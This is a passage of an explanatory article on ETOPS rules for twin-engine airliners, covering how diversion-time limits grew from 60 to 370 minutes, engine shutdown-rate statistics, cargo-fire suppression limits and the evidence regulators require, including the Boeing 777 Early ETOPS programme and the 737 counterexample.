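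The 15 minutes allow for holding or a second approach at the alternate. During the American rulemaking, the British regulator pointed out that the stated system times for its aircraft already included this margin, and the FAA agreed that European rules should not count it twice.

The FAA puts the historical rate of fires in cargo and baggage holds at about one in 10 million flight hours, and one of its offices received five reports of them between 1999 and 2004. On an eight-hour flight, a cargo fire is about 40 times as likely as the basic estimate for losing both engines. With 1,000 such flights a day, there would be a fire every three or four years. An aircraft can survive a fire if the suppression system works, but the fire could become fatal if the diversion outlasts the system.

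### Different speeds beyond 180 minutes

For longer diversions, airlines correct for wind and temperature in two calculations. The calculation for cargo fire suppression uses the normal speed with all engines running, and the one for the next most limited system uses the one-engine speed.

Suppose an alternate is 1,600 nautical miles away, or 240 minutes at 400 knots on one engine. The aircraft flies at 480 knots with both engines running and has a 60-knot headwind.

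| Calculation | Ground speed | Flying time | System must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo fire: all engines, forecast wind | 420 knots | 229 minutes | 244 minutes |
| Other systems: one engine, forecast wind | 340 knots | 282 minutes | 297 minutes |
| For comparison, one engine in still air | 400 knots | 240 minutes | 255 minutes |

The first calculation assumes that the fire and an engine failure won't happen together. The advisory group saw an analysis showing that this combination was extremely improbable at the worst point of the flight. A rough calculation supports this, giving a chance of about one in 60 billion per flight hour with a shutdown rate of 0.01 and a four-hour diversion, if the two events are independent.

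Adding the wind can make the fire rule less strict. In the example, the system needs to last 11 minutes less than under the still-air method, because flying on both engines saves more time than the headwind adds. The new method is stricter only when the headwind exceeds 80 knots. Still air is good enough for shorter diversions partly because the slow one-engine speed already gives an aircraft with a cargo fire some protection against headwinds.

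Air New Zealand called the wind correction unreasonable, and FedEx and United agreed. The FAA replied that airlines already use forecast winds to plan their fuel. It expects an airline to plan a route first in still air, then with the winds typical of each season, and then with the forecast on the day. If the headwind would make the diversion last longer than the system can, the flight can't use that route. The agency also expects manufacturers to provide more than the minimum 15 minutes, and tells airlines to have another plan for any part of a route where the margin is small.

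### Other limits, and aircraft they don't cover

KLM argued that cargo fire suppression was the only time limit worth including. The FAA disagreed because many diversions have nothing to do with a fire. The agency requires the manufacturer to state how long the fire suppression system lasts and how long the next most limited system lasts, which on some aircraft may be the fuel supply. Boeing asked to use the all-engine speed for other systems unrelated to the engines, but the FAA said nobody had identified a system that would justify it.

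The time-limited system rule applies unevenly. A twin must meet it even on a 75-minute route in the Caribbean, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. A passenger aircraft with four engines can be 179 minutes from an airport without having to meet it. ALPA wanted the limit to apply below 180 minutes too. The FAA acknowledged the disparity but said that refitting all the larger aircraft would cost far more than the safety benefit was worth.

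The rule also excludes freighter-only holds that control a fire without relying on a limited supply of extinguishing agent, because they have no time limit to plan around. Beyond the threshold, ICAO's approach is similar to the FAA's. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Standards Document Extended Diversion Time Operations* (2025) says the international standards allow longer diversions for twins because of their reliability record, and require operators of larger aircraft to consider time-limited systems.

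### Why diversions should still be short

The FAA concluded that engines need not set the limit, but it still preferred diversions of 180 minutes or less. EASA gives operators the same advice.

The engine formula supports this, since the risk rises with diversion time even when it is low. On a 16-hour flight, raising the limit from three hours to five increases the chance of losing both engines by about 40%, whatever the shutdown rate. That increase matters little when the starting risk is tiny, but the extra two hours also affect dangers for which nobody has a good formula. Medical emergencies, for example, "defy risk analysis", according to the FAA.

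Some faults also become harder to manage the longer a flight continues. EASA's examples include controls so heavy that they would exhaust the pilots, a fuel system that needs constant balancing, and a cabin that becomes dangerously hot. A crew might manage heavy controls for an hour but be too tired to land safely after five. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires manufacturers to consider the crew's workload and the physical needs of everyone on board for the longest diversion they want approved.

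## How did the limit grow from 60 minutes to more than five hours?

The diversion limit for twin-engine aircraft rose from 60 minutes in 1953 to 370 minutes in 2014. The engine formula supports the longest limits, but regulators allowed several of the earlier increases without it, relying on mild weather, extra equipment or a list of repairs.

| Year | Change | What regulators mainly relied on |
|---|---|---|
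| 1936 | Landing fields at least every 100 miles | Distance between fields |
| 1953 | 60 minutes | Experience with piston engines |
| 1964 | Three-engine jets exempt | Ability to fly on after losing two engines |
| 1977 | 75 minutes in the Caribbean | Many airports and mild weather |
| 1985 | 120 minutes, or 138 with an extension | Service record, with a fix for each known problem |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | No more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
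| 2000 | 207 minutes in the North Pacific | Extra equipment, and use only when 180 minutes would not work |
| 2007 | 240 minutes and beyond, by region or route | No more than 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
| 2011 | 330 minutes for the Boeing 777 | Approval of the whole aircraft for that time |
| 2014 | 370 minutes for the Airbus A350 | Approval of the whole aircraft for that time |

### Before jets

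According to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a law review history of ETOPS, US airlines flying piston twins first had to show in 1936 that their routes had landing fields at least every 100 miles, which kept aircraft on the route within 50 miles of a field. By 1945 the limit was measured in time, and aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 45 minutes of an adequate airport at normal cruising speed.

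In 1953 US regulators changed the limit to 60 minutes at the aircraft's speed with one engine shut down. The distance allowed may not have been much longer than before. If a piston twin flew at three-quarters of its normal speed on one engine, it covered the same distance in 60 minutes as it did in the old limit of 45 minutes at normal speed.

Reich (2003), a United Airlines captain who led the ETOPS team of the US pilots' union ALPA, dates the rule to 1956, while ICAO's *EDTO Course* dates it only to the 1950s.

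The limit made sense for the engines of the time. According to Boeing figures that DeSantis cites, a piston engine in 1952 failed about once every 4,000 hours (0.25 times per 1,000 hours), and a twin would lose both engines about once every 8 million flight hours. The simple engine formula gives the same double-failure rate for a one-hour diversion. At that rate, a fleet of 200 twins, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would average one double failure every 16 years. Boeing executives published these figures in the 1980s, when they were arguing for a longer limit, so the figures don't show how regulators chose 60 minutes.

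Piston engines also became less reliable as they grew more powerful, which favoured four smaller engines over two large ones. Even so, engines on the four-engine Boeing Stratocruiser failed so often that crews joked it was a three-engine aircraft. Few airlines minded the 60-minute limit, since most twin-engine aircraft lacked the range to cross an ocean.

In the same year, ICAO recommended a limit of 90 minutes at normal speed with all engines running, for aircraft with any number of engines. At illustrative speeds of 480 knots on two engines and 400 on one, ICAO's limit was 720 nautical miles and the American one was 400. Countries that followed ICAO therefore let twins fly almost twice as far from an airport. In 1984 an ICAO official wrote that nobody had been thinking of twins when ICAO drew up the 90-minute rule.

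### Three engines, then 75 minutes

The first big exemption went to three-engine jets. Boeing had given the 727 three engines partly because US rules on take-off in poor weather put twin-engine aircraft at a disadvantage. *Operation of Three-engine Airplanes* (1963), a proposal from the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration), argued that three-engine jets belonged with four-engine aircraft because they could fly with two engines out and still had two engines after losing one.

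Federal Aviation Agency's *Operation of Three-Engine Airplanes* (1964) took effect that April and exempted three-engine jets from the 60-minute limit. The agency waited to issue it until one of these jets had entered airline service. The jets could fly more than 90 minutes from an airport if they could still climb adequately with two engines out. Three-engine piston aircraft stayed under the limit because nobody expected anyone to build a new one.

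Pilots also had to practise landing with two engines out. Manufacturers and airlines objected that this was unnecessary because jet engines were so reliable. The agency replied that reliability made failures less likely but that "the possibility factor has not been eliminated". It set no maximum failure rate and argued instead that the aircraft could survive the failures.

Twins got their first increase in 1977. Eastern Air Lines had agreed to buy the Airbus A300, a wide-body twin, and the airline's president, Frank Borman, asked for at least 75 minutes to make better use of it. Foreign airlines had been flying A300s across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean since 1976 under ICAO's rule. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, which had many airports, good communications and stable weather. This let Eastern fly A300s from New York to San Juan and Air Florida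 fly Boeing 737s from New York to Port-au-Prince.

According to Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age*, very few airlines had permission to go beyond 60 minutes before 1985, and none could go beyond 75. These approvals depended on the region as much as the aircraft. Even today's ETOPS guidance requires no minimum experience before a 75-minute approval.

### The argument over 120 minutes

Boeing approached the FAA in 1980 about letting its new 767 cross oceans. The agency's head, Lynn Helms, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before twin-engine planes could fly long routes over water.

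Airlines wanted the 767 because it was easier to fill than a 747. DeSantis puts the cost of a flight from St Louis to Paris at $56,000 for a 747 with 370 passengers and $30,000 for a 767 with 190. The 767 cost slightly more per passenger ($158 against $151), but an airline could fly it on a route that would leave a 747 half empty.

Helms worried mainly about the aircraft's other systems after an engine failure. An aircraft that has lost an engine flies lower, where ice is more likely, and the remaining engine has to power de-icing and the other essential systems while keeping the aircraft in the air. Boeing responded by adding a fourth electrical generator, driven by a hydraulic motor, and offering enough cargo fire suppression for the whole diversion. Helms had become more favourable by the time he left the agency in January 1984.

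Dick Taylor, a Boeing vice-president, argued from statistics that the chance of two unrelated engine failures on one flight was tiny, and that extra engines gave no protection if the aircraft ran out of fuel. He also pointed out that other countries already allowed long flights by twins. This was a fair point, but a few years without an accident were little evidence about the risk of an event that might happen once in many millions of hours.

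Pilots and one of Boeing's rivals were more cautious. A representative of the British pilots' union compared the idea to allowing single-engine passenger flights over water. McDonnell Douglas, which made twin-engine planes but had no long-range model to sell, called it a "totally new risk".

In 1983 an ICAO study group said the 90-minute rule for twins was "only guidance material without any rationale to back it up", and recommended a 60-minute limit. Airbus objected that its twins had operated successfully under the existing rule. The group eventually decided that twins could fly beyond 60 minutes only with special approval, for which the aircraft, its engines and the airline all had to qualify. This made some existing flights harder to approve in countries that had used the 90-minute rule.

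On 1 February 1985 a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris under a draft of the FAA's new guidance, with 11 FAA representatives on board. It stayed within 75 minutes of an airport, which made the route only 76 nautical miles shorter than under the 60-minute limit. The 767 burned about 10,000 lb of fuel an hour, compared with 17,000 for the three-engine Lockheed L-1011 that TWA normally used. The FAA issued the final guidance in June, allowing up to 120 minutes. At 400 knots, that was 800 nautical miles, only slightly more than ICAO's old limit.

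### Fixing every known problem

The FAA approved aircraft for ETOPS between 1985 and 1989 without a defined standard of engine reliability. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA described its early method as "fix all problems". Engineers listed a correction for each propulsion problem an aircraft type had experienced in service, and airlines had to make every correction on the list. When new problems appeared, the FAA reviewed them and often added corrections.

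DeSantis reports 25 incidents on about 13,000 ETOPS flights between May 1985 and December 1986, including 21 in which the aircraft turned back or diverted. Only six of the 25 happened more than 60 minutes from an airport. An FAA official admitted being "a little surprised" by the number of engine problems in the first six months. Three times, maintenance mistakes left an engine short of oil and the crew had to shut it down. In one incident, mechanics had not properly tightened a part on a gearbox.

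DeSantis says the 1984 draft already set a maximum of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, but cites the 1988 guidance for the figure. ICAO also lists it under the 1988 guidance. The FAA says the original document had no such standard, and its account is more convincing because it granted the approvals. The figure may well have been in circulation earlier, because a Boeing employee told DeSantis that calculations had shown 0.05 to be safe for 120 minutes.

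Fixing every known problem is a good way to start when there is little data. One loose part can reveal a mistake that mechanics could repeat across the fleet, and nobody needs a reliable failure rate to correct it. But the method doesn't show how safe the aircraft has become or when it is safe enough.

In December 1988 the FAA revised the guidance and added the missing number, a target against which it could compare a fleet's shutdown rate. It also kept the practice of fixing known problems. Airlines had started to object to constant upgrades over which they had no say. In April 1990 the FAA decided to demand further changes to approved aircraft only if their reliability fell short or some other unsafe condition arose. It would impose those changes through airworthiness directives, its formal orders to correct unsafe aircraft, instead of revising the list.

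### From 120 minutes to 180

By 1987 manufacturers and airlines wanted a 180-minute limit. The 120-minute limit ruled out flights from the US mainland to Hawaii and some routes to South America. A longer limit would also give crews more alternate airports to choose from, so they could avoid a nearby one with bad weather.

Boeing and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney sent supporting data to the FAA. Between September 1985 and May 1987, no Pratt & Whitney engine on a 767 had shut down in the ETOPS part of a flight, when the plane is more than 60 minutes from an airport. This was encouraging but not very strong evidence. If 13,000 flights each spent two hours in that part, with two engines running, the total was 52,000 engine-hours. A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would produce only about one shutdown in that time. The FAA's Jerald Davis said the record needed to grow, because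 no combination of aircraft and engine had yet reached a million engine-hours.

The FAA also had a critical report that it had commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The MIT researchers found no clear statement of how regulators were assessing the risk, and said that ICAO's models lacked rigour. They warned that a headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, while equipment such as cargo fire suppression might last only a few minutes beyond the planned time. They also thought it odd that passengers might be on board the first time a crew flew an approved diversion on one engine. The FAA at first refused to give ALPA the report, and released it in April 1988, a year after it was completed.

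In January 1988 three 767s diverted with engine trouble within four days, two of them on ETOPS flights. The next month the FAA's new head, Allan McArtor, told staff to speed up work on the 180-minute rule. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* wrote that the agency was under strong pressure from manufacturers that wanted to expand their markets.

The final guidance came out on 30 December 1988. It required a lower shutdown rate for 180 minutes than for 120, which partly answered the MIT complaint about unclear risk assessment. The warning about headwinds had less effect. The FAA did not require airlines to allow for wind when checking time-limited systems until 2007, and then only for diversions beyond 180 minutes.

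American Airlines received the first 180-minute approval in April 1989, after a test flight from Dallas to Hawaii. Its 767-200s had a shutdown rate of 0.019, just inside the limit, and its newer 767-300s had never had a shutdown.

### Why 138 and 207 minutes?

The 138-minute and 207-minute limits are 15% longer than the 120-minute and 180-minute limits. They were meant to deal with gaps between airports and were not derived from the risk formula.

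The 1985 guidance allowed 138 minutes for airlines that met special requirements on engine reliability, training, equipment and procedures. The FAA dropped this option in 1988, when it introduced 180 minutes. It brought 138 minutes back in 1994 because some airlines needed more than 120 minutes but did not have approval for 180. Bad weather at one airport, such as Keflavik, could keep such an airline from making an ocean crossing. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) replaced the separate policy letter on 138 minutes.

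The 207-minute limit came from a similar problem in the North Pacific. Boeing and Airbus jointly asked regulators for an extension in 1996, and the US airlines' association made a formal request in 1999. The US military had abandoned long-standing diversion airfields such as Adak in the Aleutian Islands, so bad weather at one of the remaining airports could leave a gap too wide for the 180-minute limit.

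The FAA approved the extension in 2000 for airlines that already held a 180-minute approval. They could use the extra 27 minutes only in the North Pacific, when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The aircraft also needed a more robust electrical supply for its fuel pumps, which effectively excluded the 767. ALPA was sceptical at first but supported the change after the FAA agreed to review all its ETOPS guidance, including whether similar rules should apply to aircraft with three or four engines.

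When the FAA proposed to turn its guidance into regulation in 2003, it kept the same permitted shutdown rate for the North Pacific extension as for ordinary 180-minute flights. If the extension had come from the engine formula, one would expect a lower rate. In the simple version of that formula, a 15% longer diversion raises the chance of losing both engines by 15%, so keeping the risk constant would mean reducing the permitted rate from 0.02 to about 0.0187.

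The slightly higher risk seems reasonable for an exception that few flights would need. The exception was also easy to limit, because an airline was not allowed to use the 207-minute limit just to save fuel.

### Did ETOPS make engines better?

The FAA counted at least a thirtyfold increase in ETOPS flights worldwide, from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. By April 1992 ETOPS flights made up a third of North Atlantic crossings. The FAA's count ends before the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 entered service.

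Engines became more reliable over the same period. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought the industry could do no better than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. That is at least 25 times lower than the rate for the piston engines of 1952, though still short of the hundredfold improvement that ICAO's course gives for today's jets.

The FAA says its ETOPS requirements "contributed greatly" to the reliability of engines on twins. They may have done so by making airlines investigate shutdowns and manufacturers correct the causes. Both risked losing valuable routes if the shutdown rate stayed high. Pratt & Whitney encouraged airlines to look for the frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts that had caused earlier shutdowns. Mechanics also began to compare engine readings over time to catch faults before an engine failed.

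The best evidence that ETOPS maintenance practices reduce engine shutdowns comes from four-engine 747s, which the rules did not cover. In 1991 United Airlines said that it had applied the practices to its 747s and greatly reduced their shutdowns. The practices probably helped, since United did not need them to get permission to fly. But this is one airline's account of its own success, and DeSantis gives no before-and-after figures.

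Jet engines were also improving long before ETOPS. In 1958 the FAA required an overhaul at least every 1,000 hours, and by 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours. Airlines had financial reasons to prevent engine shutdowns too. At an industry seminar in 1991, their representatives put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, while another industry study estimated the average annual profit from an aircraft at about $639,000.

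Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also improved. The FAA attributes some of this to lessons learned from ETOPS, but better designs could have improved both these engines and those on twins without any new rules. ETOPS probably made engines more reliable, mainly through maintenance and fixes for known faults, but the halving of the shutdown rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

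### The dispute over the 2003 proposal

By 2000 a large part of long-haul aviation operated under FAA exceptions to a rule from the piston era. The FAA set up a working group of more than 50 representatives of airlines, manufacturers, pilots, regulators and the families of accident victims. According to Reich, who represented ALPA, the group worked for two and a half years and produced a 231-page report. The FAA published it largely unchanged as a proposal in November 2003.

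The proposal let twins fly more than 180 minutes from an airport and applied ETOPS requirements to larger aircraft for the first time. Boeing, the US airlines' association and ALPA supported it but were "increasingly isolated", according to FlightGlobal.

Airbus, the European Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the British pilots' union and a group representing the families of air crash victims opposed longer limits for twin-engine aircraft. FedEx, Northwest Airlines and Singapore Airlines objected to the new requirements for aircraft with three or four engines. They said they would have to pay for extra equipment with no evidence that it would improve safety.

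One disagreement was over whether a twin could be as safe as a four-engine aircraft after losing an engine. Learmount, a *Flight International* journalist, reported before the proposal came out that Boeing wanted captains of twins to have more freedom to continue past a "hostile" airfield. Boeing's Chet Ekstrand accepted that the captain of a four-engine aircraft might weigh the same situation differently, but said this was no reason to remove the choice by regulation. The JAA replied that the right decision depended on how many backup systems the aircraft still had, and that four-engine aircraft had more. The FAA kept the requirement for twins to land at the nearest suitable airport.

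In March 2003, a United 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other, against headwinds, before landing safely in Hawaii. The flight gave supporters of longer limits a good example, since it showed that the aircraft's systems could handle a diversion of nearly three hours. It provided little evidence about how often the second engine would fail, because a failure in those three hours was very unlikely anyway.

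Commercial interests explain some of the positions. Boeing was selling the twin-engine 777 against the four-engine Airbus A340, which had an advantage on remote routes as long as twins could not fly them. Airlines that already owned larger aircraft did not want to pay to modify them. But the pilots' unions and victims' families, who had no aircraft to sell, were also on both sides.

ALPA supported the proposal because remote airports were closing, which affected every long-range aircraft. It wanted the longer limits for twins to come with better protection for everyone.

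The immediate effect on routes was small. Norris, also writing in *Flight International*, reported that about 95% of the world's ETOPS routes were already within 180 minutes of an airport. The more important change was that the requirements would become regulations, so airlines would no longer operate under exceptions granted through guidance.

The FAA relaxed some requirements in its final rule of 2007. It dropped the special maintenance programme for aircraft with more than two engines, because they had enough engines to cope with a failure. It exempted freighters with more than two engines because it could not justify the cost. Passenger aircraft with three or four engines got six years to meet the fire-suppression requirement. The extra time mattered because many 747s had only 90 minutes' protection.

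Critics also found an error in the FAA's economic case. The proposal counted new opportunities for operators of larger aircraft as a benefit, although no rule had stopped them from flying those routes. The FAA accepted the correction and instead based the benefits on safety, along with possible fuel savings for twins.

### Beyond 180 minutes

The 2007 rule relied more directly on the engine formula, which had suggested that a shutdown rate of 0.01 would allow practically unrestricted diversion times. The FAA still approved longer limits only where airlines needed them. For example, it did not extend the 240-minute limit to the North Atlantic, which had enough airports. For the 240-minute limit, the working group had chosen regions such as the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific between the US West Coast and Australia. It recommended approving longer limits one pair of cities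 at a time.

Air New Zealand made the first flight under a 240-minute limit in 2011, from Los Angeles to Auckland. It could have flown the route under its 180-minute limit, but the longer limit allowed a slightly more direct path. That December, the FAA approved the 777 for 330 minutes. Air New Zealand first used that limit four years later between Auckland and Buenos Aires, a route with very few airports along the way.

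Engine reliability was no longer the main obstacle to longer limits. Both engine types on the Boeing 787 had approval for 330 minutes in 2011, but the aircraft entered service with approval for only 180 and did not receive its 330-minute approval until 2014. DeSantis attributes the delay to a new requirement for more low-fuel warnings.

That October, before the A350 had entered airline service, EASA approved it for diversions of up to 370 minutes. Airbus had opposed longer limits for twins in 2003, when it was selling the A340, and now had a twin with a longer limit than any Boeing.

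At 400 knots, 370 minutes is about 2,470 nautical miles. On a flat map, a circle with that radius covers about 38 times the area of the old 60-minute circle. Under the simple formula, a twin with a shutdown rate of 0.01 and a 370-minute diversion would have one double engine failure in about 810 million flight hours. That is roughly a hundredth of the rate for a 1952 piston twin that stayed within 60 minutes of an airport.

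## What evidence must be shown before a longer diversion is allowed?

Before allowing a longer diversion, a regulator wants evidence that the aircraft's engines rarely shut down and that the airline can keep them that reliable. The traditional evidence is a record of flights under a shorter limit. But modern engines fail so seldom that even a large record contains only a few shutdowns, and a new aircraft has no record. Regulators therefore also accept evidence from tests and from checks on how manufacturers and airlines work.

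### The record an aircraft needs

A new combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will approve it for ETOPS, though the agency accepts fewer if other evidence makes up for the missing hours. The hours come from the worldwide fleet, including aircraft that never fly far from an airport. Regulators calculate the engine shutdown rate over the past 12 months.

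The highest permitted rate depends on the diversion time the manufacturer wants. The last two columns of the table follow from that rate.

| Diversion time | Highest rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Engine-hours without a shutdown that would show the rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 60,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 150,000 |
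| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 300,000 |

An aircraft with a shutdown rate above 0.02 needs planned fixes to be approved for 120-minute diversions. The FAA can also approve an aircraft whose rate is slightly above a limit, for example when the fleet is so small that one shutdown distorts the rate.

The FAA set no limit for aircraft types with more than two engines because it feared that such a high limit would encourage a lower standard than manufacturers already achieved.

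### How much does the record prove?

The last column of the table comes from the chance of a clean record. If engines shut down at a steady rate r, the chance of no shutdowns in H engine-hours is:

e^(−r × H)

An engine with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours has a 5% chance of accumulating about 150,000 hours without a shutdown, and the chance is smaller if the rate is higher.

The FAA requires a shutdown rate at or below the limit, not zero shutdowns. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours give exactly the limit of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. That is weaker evidence than a record with no shutdowns, because an engine with a higher underlying rate may have been lucky.

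| True rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.03 | 7.5 | 24% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 7% |

An engine 50% over the limit would pass about one time in four, and an engine exactly at the limit would fail more than a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.02, the fleet could have at most one shutdown in 250,000 hours. Five shutdowns are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.042, at which losing both engines would be more than four times as likely as at 0.02.

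Fixing the known causes of shutdowns, as the FAA has required since 1985, helps fill the gap. EASA uses engineering judgement to estimate how much these fixes will help and counts the predicted improvement towards its target. This makes sense, but the approval then depends on the fixes working as well as predicted.

The formula also treats all engine-hours as equal. A part that cracks after 3,000 hours will not have cracked in 250 new engines that have each run for 1,000 hours, even though the fleet total is 250,000. EASA therefore considers the age of the most heavily used engines as well as the total, and expects an individual engine to need 3,000 to 4,000 hours in service before its problems become apparent.

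EASA normally asks for less service overall. Its guidance calls for 12 months and 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine, or 50,000 for one derived from an engine already approved for ETOPS, on the view that modern engines reach stable reliability by then. But even with no shutdowns, 100,000 hours would show with 95% confidence only that the shutdown rate was below 0.03 per 1,000 engine-hours, and 50,000 hours only that it was below 0.06. European approval at this stage must therefore rely heavily on tests, evidence from related engines and judgement. EASA does not treat an engine family as mature until it has run for 500,000 hours and every approved model has met its target for at least two years.

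### The record an airline needs

The airline has to qualify separately under Appendix P to part 121 of the US rules. The FAA gives these experience requirements for twins in its guidance:

| Diversion time | Experience normally needed |
|---|---|
| 75 or 90 minutes | Little or none |
| 120 minutes | 12 consecutive months flying the same aircraft and engine combination |
| 180 minutes | 12 consecutive months of 120-minute ETOPS with that combination |
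| 207 minutes, North Pacific | An existing 180-minute approval |
| 240 minutes | An existing 180-minute approval and ETOPS experience that satisfies the FAA |
| More than 240 minutes | 24 consecutive months of ETOPS at 180 minutes or more, including at least 12 at 240 with that combination |

An airline that took every step in turn with a new aircraft type would need at least four years to get approval for diversions longer than 240 minutes. For approvals up to 180 minutes, the FAA can shorten the wait if the airline has a good record with a related engine on another aircraft. It can also lengthen the wait, for example if the airline has not yet had to do heavy maintenance on the new type.

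Before allowing a diversion time of 180 minutes, EASA normally expects the airline to have at least 12 months of experience with the aircraft. For anything longer, the airline must already have a 180-minute approval and ETOPS experience with the same airframe and engine combination, but EASA does not specify a number of additional months.

### The small-fleet problem

In a year, the regulator learns much more about a large airline's engines than about a small one's. In an example from the FAA, an airline has ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, so its engines run for a total of 73,000 hours a year. One shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, above the limit of 0.01, and the rate stays there for a year because it is a 12-month average. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and still be just under the limit.

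Suppose both airlines' engines have a true shutdown rate of 0.005, half the limit. The small airline still has a 31% chance of at least one shutdown in a year, which would put it over the limit of 0.01. The large airline would need eight shutdowns to exceed the limit, and the chance of that is about 3%. Luck can also hide a problem. If poor maintenance raised the small airline's true rate to 0.02, the airline would still have a 23% chance of a year without a shutdown.

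Manufacturers and airlines worried that regulators would withdraw approvals because of one unlucky shutdown. The FAA replied that it would not withdraw an airline's approval for a high shutdown rate alone. Airlines must investigate every shutdown, and a rate somewhat above the world-fleet limit triggers a wider review of the airline's operation for shared causes. EASA reviews small fleets case by case, which is reasonable because one shutdown is weak evidence of the underlying rate.

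Small fleets also build up hours slowly. The ten-aircraft fleet would take almost three and a half years to reach 250,000 engine-hours, while the larger one would take about four months. The maker of a new long-range twin would therefore be selling an aircraft that its first customers could not yet use on many of the routes they had bought it for.

### How the Boeing 777 qualified without a record

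Boeing wanted the 777 to have ETOPS approval from its first day in service, but the FAA had no procedure for that. In May 1994 the agency issued special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular aircraft type. These let Boeing replace the missing service record with a programme, known as Early ETOPS, of design work, testing and problem reporting. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise the programme, contains the full text.

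Boeing first had to review the design, manufacturing and operating problems of its earlier aircraft, system by system, and identify what it had done to prevent each one from recurring on the 777. The review also covered suppliers' parts, including, where possible, how those parts had performed on other manufacturers' aircraft.

The endurance tests came next. One engine of each type, mounted in its complete housing, ran through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. Boeing's data indicated that 95% of significant new types of failure appear within the first 3,000 flights. An aircraft with each engine type then had to complete 1,000 flight cycles, at least 500 of them with an engine that had already been through the ground test or was similarly worn.

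An FAA board reviewed the problems that came up. If a fault could shut down an engine and needed a major redesign, the board could delay approval or reduce the diversion time unless Boeing convinced the board that it had a solution.

Problem reporting had to continue for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service. During that time, one test engine had to stay more heavily used than any engine in the fleet, so that engineers had a chance to find age-related faults before they appeared on a passenger flight.

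On 30 May 1995, just before the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines entered service, the FAA approved it for diversions of up to 180 minutes. The European authorities initially allowed only 120 minutes. EASA later accepted approval at entry into service, provided the manufacturer completes an agreed plan. If the manufacturer falls short, EASA can grant a shorter diversion time. EASA's version of the 3,000-cycle engine test includes deliberately unbalanced rotors, which make the engine vibrate, and three simulated diversions at high power.

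None of the 777's three original engine types had a shutdown in its first year of service. Their 12-month shutdown rates later peaked at 0.016 for Rolls-Royce, 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney and, for one month, 0.021 for General Electric. The FAA considered these rates within the 0.02 standard, but there was almost no margin. It listed 24 engine problems from the first few years and labelled eight of them as in-flight shutdowns. Mechanics caused one by leaving a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during an upgrade, and a related mistake caused another six weeks later. Several of the other problems could have led to shutdowns in different circumstances.

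### Why the FAA changed the 1,000-cycle test

A thousand test flights are far too few to measure a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. Even if the flights averaged two hours, the two engines would run for only 4,000 engine hours in total, and the expected number of shutdowns would be 0.08. An aircraft with ten times the permitted rate would still have about a 45% chance of completing every flight without a shutdown.

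The FAA had never expected the test to measure the rate. It reasoned that serious failures should be so rare that even one would suggest an unsuitable design. It chose a large number of flights because the shutdown rate during take-off is 6 to 16 times the average, and maintenance mistakes also tend to show up early in a flight.

The FAA's final changes in October 2003 replaced the 1,000 flight cycles with a demonstration that the aircraft could handle long flights and diversions (Federal Register, 2003). The ground test already covered repeated take-offs, and only 91 of the 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more. On short flights, for example, trapped water has little time to freeze and moving parts have little time to jam in the cold. The new programme included maximum-length diversions on one engine, diversions with other systems failed, and long, cold flights after the aircraft had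 stood in humid weather. Boeing could spread the flying over several aircraft, which saved time and showed how much the aircraft varied.

The FAA also began to require engineers to take the ground-test engine completely apart and analyse anything abnormal. It had reviewed the original 777 tests and concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the engine failure types that appeared early in service. The engine makers had voluntarily taken their test engines apart and recorded some of the warning signs, but they classed them as minor deviations, and nobody had to investigate how they might develop. Closer inspection was probably a better use of effort than more test flights, because it could reveal a fault before it caused a shutdown.

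### The Boeing 737 counterexample

Boeing proposed a similar but less demanding programme for the 737 Next Generation, without the 1,000 flights. The FAA didn't issue special conditions for it, but agreed that the design review, ground test and other work justified cutting the required service from 250,000 engine-hours to 15,000.

The fleet passed 15,000 hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. By the formula above, an engine with a shutdown rate of 0.1, twice the limit for 120 minutes, would have had a 22% chance of reaching that total without one. The first shutdown came on 9 May, after about 30,000 hours and before the FAA had finished its assessment. Five more followed by the end of July, and the rate peaked at 0.085.

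The six shutdowns had three causes. Airlines were putting the new aircraft into service so quickly that problems appeared faster than Boeing and the engine maker could correct them. This rapid growth later lowered the shutdown rate, because engine-hours kept rising after the shutdowns stopped. The FAA approved the aircraft for 120 minutes about a year after it entered service, when it had had six shutdowns in about 300,000 engine-hours, a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours.

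The Federal Register notice concludes that a lack of significant failures in testing does not guarantee reliability in service. The FAA nevertheless defended Early ETOPS, arguing that if it had approved the 737 before the first shutdown, the reporting system would have revealed the problems in time for the agency to order corrections or withdraw the approval.

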